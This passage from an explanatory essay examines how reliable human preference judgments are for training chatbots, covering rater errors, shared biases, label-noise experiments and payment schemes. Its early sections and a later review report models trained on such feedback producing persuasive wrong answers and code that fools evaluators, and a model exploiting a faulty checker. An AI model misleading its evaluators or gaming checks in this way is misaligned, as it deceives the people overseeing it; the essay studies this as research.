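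The trained model's programs were also harder to follow, so the student evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find, so evaluators going by what they could see would have preferred the trained model's worse program.

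### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the reading passages to a few hundred tokens before the model received them. They had GPT-4o check the examples, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

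The critics then repeated the training for the reading questions, using the reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

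The critics didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The software also cut off about 30% of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

In that version, the original researchers reply that many companies without the resources of the leading laboratories also have to shorten their training texts. They hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned this.

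I think the critics are right that the reading experiment is poor evidence that RLHF, done properly, teaches models to mislead people. But their objections don't change the fact that evaluators who had the whole passage and earned more for being right still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The faulty reward model also resembles a rater who lacks the facts, since both can reward only what sounds right. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on such judgments can produce persuasive mistakes, and that the same votes can lead to better answers if the reward model has the information it needs.

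### When the cue is the preference

Raters who favour a short answer, such as the 53-word reply about necklaces, may simply want one. Brevity is then part of what makes the answer good for them, not a substitute for quality. The rater in the drug example would withdraw their choice on learning that the longer answer was wrong, but these raters have no comparable fact to learn.

Style adjustment treats both cases alike. It estimates which model would win if the answers had the same length and layout, which is more useful to someone who cares only about the content than to someone who has to read the answers every day. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding which features to adjust for is partly a matter of interpretation.

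An experiment could test whether raters treat length as a sign of accuracy or simply like long answers. Researchers would write a short and a padded version of the same correct answer, randomly divide raters into two groups, and give one group a reliable way to check the facts. If raters treat length as a sign of accuracy, it should matter less to those who know that both versions are correct. If they simply like long answers, it should matter equally to both groups.

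Suppose 65% of raters without the facts choose the longer version, compared with 55% of those who have them. In the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.62 and 0.20. About a third of the length effect would then come from taste, and the other two-thirds from raters using length in place of knowledge. This estimate could overstate the role of taste, because people who know that both versions are correct have little left to judge except style.

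The random assignment is important because groups that differ in knowledge can also differ in other ways. Doctors, for example, might prefer shorter answers than the general public because they are used to reading clinical notes, and a researcher comparing the two groups could mistake that preference for an effect of knowledge. The public rankings can't isolate the effect of knowledge either, because they don't record which voters were able to check an answer.

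For emotional support, there may be no fact to reveal to raters. A rater might like a reply that takes the user's side and still like it after any amount of thought. The closest equivalent to revealing a fact would be finding out weeks later how the user was doing. Chi and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time, but their own study measured only the replies.

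## Do bad judgments average out, and what harm do they do?

A developer with thousands of judgments can tolerate many mistakes if they cancel out. Careless clicks mostly do, although they increase the number of judgments needed for a reliable result. Mistakes that many raters share do not cancel out, and collecting more judgments can make the wrong answer look more certain.

### When a majority beats its members

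The case for trusting a crowd goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) places among the results behind the idea that crowds are wise. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that people choose between two options, vote independently, and all have the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often than any one member. For example, eleven raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. As before, "right" means the choice a rater would stand by if properly informed.

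If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives eleven raters a correct majority only about 25% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it fails in courtrooms and many expert panels because everyone judges from the same evidence. The same is true of raters, who all read the same two answers. If one answer contains a convincing invented statistic, it can fool all of them.

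The last column of this table shows what happens when mistakes cluster on certain pairs. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the first case. But each is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and only 30% of the time on the other quarter, where something misleads the raters.

| Raters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Right 60% of the time overall, but misled on a quarter of pairs |
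|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

In the last case, even a million raters would get only 75% of the pairs right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a crowd grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

Shared errors also reduce what each extra rater is worth. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is γ, then n raters are worth about as much as

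n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about ten. Measuring γ for preference raters is difficult, because it requires knowing which of their judgments were wrong.

### What happens to the scores

OpenAI had only one rater judge most of its InstructGPT comparisons, so it could not take a majority vote on them. Instead, the reward model averages the judgments by fitting its scores to many similar comparisons by different people.

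Suppose answer A deserves a score one point above answer B, so that 73% of careful raters choose A. If 30% of all raters click at random, the share choosing A falls to

0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50% = 66%.

The Bradley–Terry model converts 66% into a score gap of 0.67, so A still wins, but by less than the true gap of 1. Extra raters make the estimate more precise without moving it closer to 1. Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion (a true gap of 3 becomes about 1.5), though their order stays the same. The developer needs a little over twice as many raters to be as sure as before that A is ahead.

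Now suppose nobody clicks at random, but 35% of raters always pick the longer answer, and B is longer. Of the other 65%, 73% choose A, so A gets 47.5% of the votes on average and B usually wins. With eleven raters, A would still get a majority by luck about 43% of the time, but with 1,001 raters, that falls to about 6%.

If A had been the longer answer, the same raters would have added to its lead. Over many pairs, a reward model fitted to their choices therefore gives extra points for length, and training the chatbot on those points can magnify a modest bias. For example, a reward model might count length half as much as quality, where the two are unrelated. If a chatbot writes 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will be about one standard deviation longer than average. Its quality will be about 2.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3 if length didn't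 count. The loss in quality would be greater if the reward model gave points for something more common in bad answers, such as confidence about things the model has made up.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped chatbot replies, also tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model. The test used Anthropic's early dataset, with about 161,000 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on each version. A random click picks the wrong answer half the time, so reversing 10% of labels is like having 20% of raters click at random.

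Wu measured the reward signal as the average score gap between the preferred and the rejected reply in the test pairs. A curve fitted to the results suggests that this gap halved with 16% of labels reversed for the small model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher, changed little at first. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%.

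The smaller gap alone is weak evidence of harm, though Wu sees a hidden danger in it because developers usually check accuracy. Random errors should shrink the gap, as the arithmetic above shows, and halving every score would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

A second test comes closer to what users would experience. Wu had a chatbot write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the reply it scored highest, and then scored those selections with the reward model trained on the unaltered labels. That clean model's own selections scored 0.335 higher than replies chosen at random. For the model trained with half the labels reversed, the improvement disappeared. The damaged models' scores for their own selections kept rising as the number of replies increased, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. But any scoring method would produce that pattern,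 even assigning random numbers, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

The "gold" scorer in this test was trained on the same crowd's labels, before Wu reversed any. It can therefore measure how far a damaged model departs from the original crowd, but not how far the crowd departed from good judgment. If the whole crowd liked replies with dead links, the gold scorer would probably rate them highly too. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, because Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about 24% of the time, although some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste.

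The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as after reversing half of all labels at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on 23%. Raters are least reliable on close pairs, so this is a bad sign for real datasets. But the test was harsher than real rating errors, because Wu reversed every pair in the closest 30%, while people who can't decide between two replies pick the worse one about half the time.

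Random errors may even strengthen a surface cue. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. (Wu's abbreviated version of this result, a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, compares two different kinds of correlation. On the first kind, the figure at 50% was 0.15.)

Other experiments don't settle how serious random reversals are. Wu cites research in which reward models seemed to work adequately until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a 10% increase in reversed labels cut a chatbot's win rate (how often its answers won comparisons) by 30%. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns the accuracy of reward models and the second the win rate of a finished chatbot.

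Very large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, but nobody found the bug until months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Bad votes on public ranking sites can mislead people who choose a model as well as those who train one. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, treated them as correct, and replaced 10% with random votes. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

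The model that rose five places had fallen two when only 5% of votes were random, so much of this movement was probably due to chance. The three models together also appeared in less than 10% of the data, which makes their positions easier to change. A change of five places may reflect only a small change in score if the models in the middle of the table have similar scores.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used almost the same data in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* and found that removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed which model came first. Their software searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in the two removed votes the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd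 and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model gives such upsets a lot of weight, for the same reason that a surprising label changes a reward model more than an expected one.

| Ranking | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
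| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is steadier because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the top two (GPT-4 and Claude-v1) may have been further apart. The basketball figures support this explanation. NBA results contain no random votes, yet removing 17 games changes which team ranks first. Such sensitivity mostly shows that the top two are nearly tied, so a reader loses very little by treating them as equal.

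Random votes therefore do the most harm to rankings where the models are hardest to tell apart, which is also where a mistake matters least. Tastes that many raters share can do more harm. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini down twelve places, and more votes from people with the same tastes would not have removed that difference.

### Working out which raters to trust

Statisticians have tried to correct unreliable judgments for decades. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often different people make mistakes when recording a patient's details, even if nobody knows the true details.

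Their method can start by assuming that the majority is right and counting how often each rater agrees with it. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It rescores the raters using the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds in favour of A are

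(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4,

so A has an 80% chance of being the better answer even though it lost the vote. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method beats a simple majority when raters make different kinds of mistakes. A later version called GLAD also estimates how difficult each question is, so that raters who get hard questions don't look worse than they are.

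Multiplying the odds treats each vote as separate evidence, so errors that raters share can distort the result. Suppose eight of ten raters always choose the longer answer, while the other two judge carefully and always choose correctly. The shorter answer is better in 40% of pairs. Because the majority always favours the longer answer, the method starts by scoring the eight as perfect and the two careful raters as right 60% of the time. Further rounds produce the same scores, so the method continues to rank the two best raters last.

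*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to chatbot training. Standard training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. The adapted version estimates each rater's reliability, infers which answer is truly preferred, and gives a comparison more weight when the reliable raters agree. Even an evenly split vote keeps at least half of the maximum weight. The approach assumes that every comparison has one true preference. The researchers describe this as a statistical convenience and don't mean that only one answer can be correct, but someone with a minority taste, such as a sincere liking for short answers in a crowd that likes long ones, will still get a low reliability score.

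Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent their own answers are across repeated questions, different wordings and different orders. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, but a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would get full weight.

All of these methods also need repeated judgments, because when only one person judges a comparison, the software can't check that person's choice against anyone else's.

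### Allowing for errors during training

A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong may still know roughly how many are. Several methods build that number into the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. Most of them modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one method, robust DPO. If ε is the share of labels that are reversed, the corrected loss is

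[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, 30% of raters clicked at random, which reverses 15% of labels and lowers A's share from 73% to 66%. Undoing that calculation gives (66% − 15%)/(1 − 0.30), which restores A's share to 73% and the score gap to 1. When half the labels are reversed (ε = 50%), the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

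The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of ε. A developer who assumed an ε of 25% in this example would get a share of 82% and a gap of about 1.5, exaggerating A's lead.

The method fails when raters judge by length. They left A with 47.5% of the votes, although it was the better answer. Assuming that 15% of labels are reversed lowers A's share to 46.5%, which increases B's lead. The formula assumes that errors affect both answers equally, and it increases the lead of whichever answer the majority already favours.

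Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair of answers instead of assuming a single rate for all of them. The estimate uses features such as the length of the answers and how clearly the model separates them. If the estimated rate is above 50%, training can push towards the answer the rater rejected. However, they assume that people first form a true preference and that something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, then corrupts it. By this definition, a rater who reads both answers carefully and believes an invented statistic has made no error.

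*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach to relabelling. Each comparison gets a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it, and anything lower reverses it, fully at 0. In the formula, a lower weight makes a label more probable whenever it contradicts the model's current preference. This helps if the model is right and the rater made a mistake. But if most raters share a bias, the model will have learned it too, and the labels that look most suspicious will include those from the few raters who noticed the problem.

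None of these repairs can detect a shared error from the labels alone. If 53% of people choose B, the data look the same whether B is better or many raters were misled. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as verified answers or judgments from better-informed raters.

### Is the problem shrinking?

One reply is that training on imperfect judgments has produced useful chatbots, so the errors can't be too harmful. Recent experiments on automatic checks give this some support. For code and mathematics, developers can reward a model when its program passes tests or its answer matches a known solution. These checks are also sometimes wrong, so researchers have measured how much error training can tolerate.

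Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs, using test results as rewards, and reversed every test result for a random share of the problems. With up to 20% of problems corrupted, the final score stayed within one percentage point of training without errors, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of nearly three points. With 30% corrupted, the score was about two points lower. But the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model never faced a check that kept making the same mistake. When they replaced the tests with a small AI judge, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.70.

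A second experiment used AI judges for medical, legal and financial questions. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that training with an inexpensive judge produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge they tried, but training with one weak judge made a small model worse. They measured improvement with three leading AI models, so they would have missed any flaws that both those models and the cheaper judges fail to detect. Researchers in both studies work for Handshake AI, which sells training data and evaluation services.

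The type of error seems to matter more than the number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop learning or ruin the model. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's success rate on arithmetic was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The same distinction applies to human raters. Scattered carelessness is expensive, but a chatbot can learn to exploit a weakness that raters share.

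Automatic checks and AI feedback can replace a lot of human rating work, but a panel of AI judges provides fewer independent judgments than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Automatic checks also depend on people to write good tests and correct answer keys. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that engineers can often fix a faulty checker, but that wrong answer keys are a persistent problem.

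News reports suggest that developers are changing what they buy from people. According to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), demand has moved from labelling towards tasks, simulated working environments and automatic checkers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that models trained on ratings became good at sounding clever without being reliable enough, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

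Spending on human input is still growing. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). The revenue covers every kind of expert work, so it doesn't show how much was spent on preference judgments.

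Developers also still buy ratings. 凤凰网 describes a worker, Katya, whose first job through Mercor was to write model answers and criteria. The client cancelled the project within days, and her next offer was to rate real conversations between users and a chatbot, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was suitable. The contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI do similar work. We can't tell from these examples what share of the human data that developers buy is preference judgments.

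The share is probably falling, since automatic checks are cheaper where they exist. Human raters are then increasingly left with judgments that no test can make, such as those about tone, tact and whether advice suits the person who asked for it. These are also the judgments where a developer is least likely to discover that most of the crowd was wrong.

Expert-written criteria may not remove shared errors. If one lawyer writes a criterion and an AI judge applies it to a thousand answers, a mistake in the criterion affects all of them, whereas the separate mistakes of a thousand raters who each judge one answer can cancel out.

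## Do pay, checks and screening produce better judgments?

Developers can try to get better judgments by paying bonuses for good work or by screening out careless raters. Bonuses have improved work on tasks where trying harder helps, and test questions catch most people who click at random. But neither gives raters knowledge they lack, and both can push out honest people with unusual tastes.

### Higher pay or a bonus

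A higher flat rate pays careless raters more too. In experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that better-paid workers did more tasks but did them no better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less.

Bonuses for good work also looked unpromising at first. In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen found little difference between fourteen incentive schemes. Of the four that tied pay to performance, only the one that penalized workers for disagreeing with each other had significantly different results from ordinary pay. But the bonus was just 3 cents on top of 30, and Ho, Suri and colleagues suspected in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that it was too small to be worth the effort.

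In one experiment, researchers paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Another group got the extra dollar regardless of how many they found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers who were offered no bonus. Including base pay, the accuracy bonus cost less, at 97 cents per worker compared with $1.50 for the guaranteed bonus.

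Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar helped because workers feared rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a client who rejects work doesn't pay for it, and the rejection damages the worker's record. So in the effort model, even a flat payment adds to b, the value of a good judgment to the rater. Consistent with this explanation, workers who were promised their 50 cents if they found just one mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without that promise.

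The promise should also have removed most of the benefit of the unconditional dollar, but the reported averages imply that workers with the promise still found about 1.5 more mistakes when they got the extra dollar. They may have doubted that the dollar was unconditional, or felt that better pay deserved better work. In a second task, spotting differences between pictures, a surprise dollar worked no better than a dollar announced in advance. That rules out surprise as the explanation, but not goodwill towards the employer, which people can feel without being surprised. The accuracy bonus beat every other scheme in this task.

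The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A five-cent bonus had almost no effect on proofreading, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. Targets of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, while a target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Workers transcribing ten short recordings of people with heavy accents got about 75% of the words right with ordinary pay, and three versions of a bonus made no significant difference. Those who spent longer on the task did no better either, which suggests that they were limited by what they could make out. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

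Some preference judgments are like the proofreading task, because a careful reader can see that one answer ignores half the question. Judging answers to a question about a drug is more like judging the recordings if the rater has no medical training. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, but the evaluators still accepted many wrong answers.

Pay isn't always necessary for accurate judgments. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues found that volunteers were about as accurate as paid workers with suitable incentives who did the same task.

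### Gold questions

To pay for accuracy, a developer has to measure it. The usual way is to mix in gold questions, which are comparisons whose answers the developer already knows. They should look like the rest of the task. The developer counts how many each rater gets right, then pays a bonus to those who reach a pass mark, or retrains or removes those who don't.

Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 2 chance on each two-way question, so the chance of getting all k right is (1/2)^k. Five questions catch 97% of random clickers, and seven catch more than 99%. People who read only some of the pairs are harder to catch. A rater who reads half of them and guesses on the rest gets 75% of the gold questions right. Raising the standard to catch that rater also fails careful people, who make the occasional slip:

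| Test | Random clicker passes | Reads half the pairs, passes | Careful but slips 5% of the time, passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 questions, no mistakes | 25% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 questions, no mistakes | 3% | 24% | 77% |
| 10 questions, no mistakes | 0.1% | 6% | 60% |
| 10 questions, one mistake allowed | 1% | 24% | 91% |
| 20 questions, two mistakes allowed | 0.02% | 9% | 92% |

Raters who know there is a pass mark may also do just enough to reach it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this problem mathematically in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, measuring how far a pass-or-fail bonus falls short of watching the rater work. When raters adjust their effort to the test, this shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. It would shrink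 faster if each rater's effort were fixed. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that a bonus proportional to the rater's score does better, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase would cut it by three-quarters.

Known answers are harder to find when the task is to say which reply is better. Liu and colleagues give the example of two similar short essays on the history of the bed. Neither is clearly better, so a rater's choice can't show whether they read them. To find clearer cases, the researchers selected the pairs for which a reward model predicted people's preference with the most confidence. In most of the six datasets they tried, the prediction matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest that human experts then check the selected pairs.

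They tested such questions on 90 Prolific raters, who chose the safer of two replies in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 of the raters, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular reply. These are the percentages of correct answers on the remaining seven pairs:

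| Type of gold question | Raters who got both right | Raters who got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2 | 81.1 |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3 | 83.3 |

Questions that looked ordinary separated good raters from worse ones somewhat better, though the groups were small. Someone clicking at random would pass a two-question test a quarter of the time. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show who judges well when the choice is difficult.

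Raters could also fail the questions with instructions despite judging the replies correctly. In one, a user asked how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the instruction was to select the reply that explained how. A rater who read both replies but missed the instruction and chose the safer one would have failed the attention check.

### Whose views survive the screening

Gold answers based on a reward model's confident predictions reflect the preferences of the earlier raters it was trained on. If those raters liked long answers, some of the gold answers will be the long ones, and new raters who also prefer long answers will find the test easier.

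Suppose 20% of raters sincerely prefer short replies and therefore give the "wrong" answer on 30% of gold questions. If a screening test has ten gold questions and allows one mistake, about 15% of these raters would pass, compared with 91% of the careful raters who share the majority's taste. The share of raters who prefer short replies would fall from 20% to 4%. The remaining raters would agree with each other more, and the developer might take that as proof that the screening had worked.

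A developer could reduce this risk by pairing a sensible reply with one that answers a different question, since hardly anyone would prefer the second. But this test checks only whether a rater is reading, raters may soon learn to spot it, and AI agents can pass it.

Screening people by their background before they start doesn't look promising. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent PluriHarms raters were, though they couldn't rule out small effects. Their measure can also misclassify careful raters as inconsistent, so a better one might reveal traits that do predict inconsistency.

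Removing inconsistent raters could also shift the crowd's overall judgment. In PluriHarms, the raters classed as more consistent gave higher harm scores, so a developer who kept only those raters would get a stricter safety filter, though not necessarily a better one.

### Checking raters against experts or themselves

A developer without gold questions can ask an expert to judge a sample of each rater's pairs and compare their choices. This works badly when people's tastes differ. If 60% of people prefer answer A, and the expert's taste is a random draw from the same public, an attentive rater will agree with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a random clicker. It would take thousands of judgments on such pairs to tell the two raters apart.

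Real datasets also contain easier pairs, but *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that in three of the four datasets it examines, an expert would still have to inspect 100 to 500 of each rater's judgments to assess them reasonably well. A company with enough expert time to do this every week could have the experts do the rating instead.

The paper's alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. If attentive raters repeat their choice 90% of the time, a test of ten repeated pairs with a pass mark of eight will pass 93% of them and 5% of random clickers. Whether a rater's taste is common or rare doesn't affect the result.

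But 90% may be optimistic. The people who judged answers to their own ChatGPT questions repeated their choices 68% of the time after three days. At that rate, only a third would pass. Asking again after a few minutes would raise the rate, partly because people would remember what they clicked. The developer should also swap the two answers' positions to catch anyone who always clicks on the left.

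### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that use other people's answers and are meant to pay raters more for honest answers. A simpler scheme would pay raters whenever they agree with another rater, but then someone who likes the short reply about necklaces and expects most people to like the long one would earn more by lying.

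*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment rule for comparisons. Take three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater reports that A is better, that rater earns $2 when the other two raters' choices put C below A and above B, and loses $2 when they put C above A and below B. Otherwise the payment is zero.

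A rater who prefers A has some evidence that A is good and B is poor, so C should have a better chance against B than against A. If the rater thinks C has a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A, they can expect to earn $2 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 40 cents, on average by reporting honestly. They would lose 40 cents on average by reporting falsely and break even on average by flipping a coin.

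Honesty pays under this rule if the other raters are honest, everyone starts with the same beliefs about the answers, and no answer looks like the favourite in advance. A rater's own preference is then a good guide to what others will prefer. But people who know that their taste is unusual can lose money by being honest. Someone who prefers B but knows that most people prefer A may also think that C has a 60% chance of being preferred to B and a 40% chance of being preferred to A. That person loses 40 cents on average by telling the truth.

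Raters could also coordinate, without communicating, by always choosing the longer answer. If A is longer than B, the first rater reports A and earns $2 whenever C's length falls between the two. With lengths in random order, this happens a third of the time, and otherwise the payment is zero. The raters average 67 cents without reading the answers, and they never lose money. Honest raters could match that only if they all ranked the answers in the same order.

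Chen and colleagues prove that if all raters follow the same strategy, no stable alternative pays more than honesty. But the proof covers only strategies that turn a rater's own preference into a report, so it doesn't cover choosing by length, which ignores that preference.

Another scheme, the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, works better for raters with minority opinions. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many people will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 35% choose the short necklace reply, and the typical prediction was 25%. Choosing it scores log(35/25) = 0.34, and choosing the long one scores log(65/75) = −0.14. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions, so they have no reason to distort them.

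The scheme relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about everyone else's. People who like short replies will usually think that taste is more common than others think it is, so they expect it to turn out more common than the crowd predicts. Answering honestly is then their best choice, provided that others are honest and everyone started with the same beliefs.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a version of the scheme that works with as few as three people. It also describes a simpler version that asks for an answer but no prediction, though no rule of that kind can make honesty strictly best for every set of beliefs a rater might hold. Coordination remains a problem. If everyone picks the longer reply and predicts that everyone else will too, their choices score log(1) = 0 and their predictions are perfect. The honest raters in the necklace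 example average only about 0.02 for their choices, and they have to read both replies.

Researchers have tried to relax the other assumptions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use and proves that it is unnecessary when the group is large and varied enough. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual scoring rules make honesty best only on average, which may not persuade someone who dislikes risk. For questions with two possible answers, they design a rule under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score.

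Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, offers a similar guarantee for rankings when raters are paid according to how many pairs they order the same way as one randomly chosen peer. The proof covers models in which each person's ranking is a noisy version of one shared ranking. It doesn't cover a group whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's. Members of such a group would often earn more by copying the majority, because the rule pays for agreement.

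There is little evidence yet that these payment rules change how preference raters behave. Chen and colleagues and Yu both tested their rules on existing data, including a survey of sushi preferences, by calculating what honest and dishonest answers would have earned. The people who ranked the sushi had no payment rule to respond to. Raters who don't understand how a rule works may also ignore it.

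### Written reasons and "I can't tell"

Asking raters to explain their choices makes careless clicking more work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that bored visitors to ranking sites might then think harder or not vote, and that the site could use the explanations to filter out bad votes, but they didn't test this. Wu's participants wrote explanations for choices they had never made that were as long as those for their real choices, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a careful judgment. A rater can also get a fluent explanation from a chatbot. Explanations may be more useful for finding out what raters noticed, for example if several praise the same invented statistic.

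Another remedy is to let people decline to judge. Indifference between two answers can be informative. Zhao and colleagues argue, about votes on close pairs, that a ranking should reflect that many models do about equally well on a lot of questions. Yet according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human preference datasets seldom include an option for indifference, because it seems to give no useful information about the two answers. A form should offer both "They're equally good" and "I can't tell", because the second describes the rater and not the answers.

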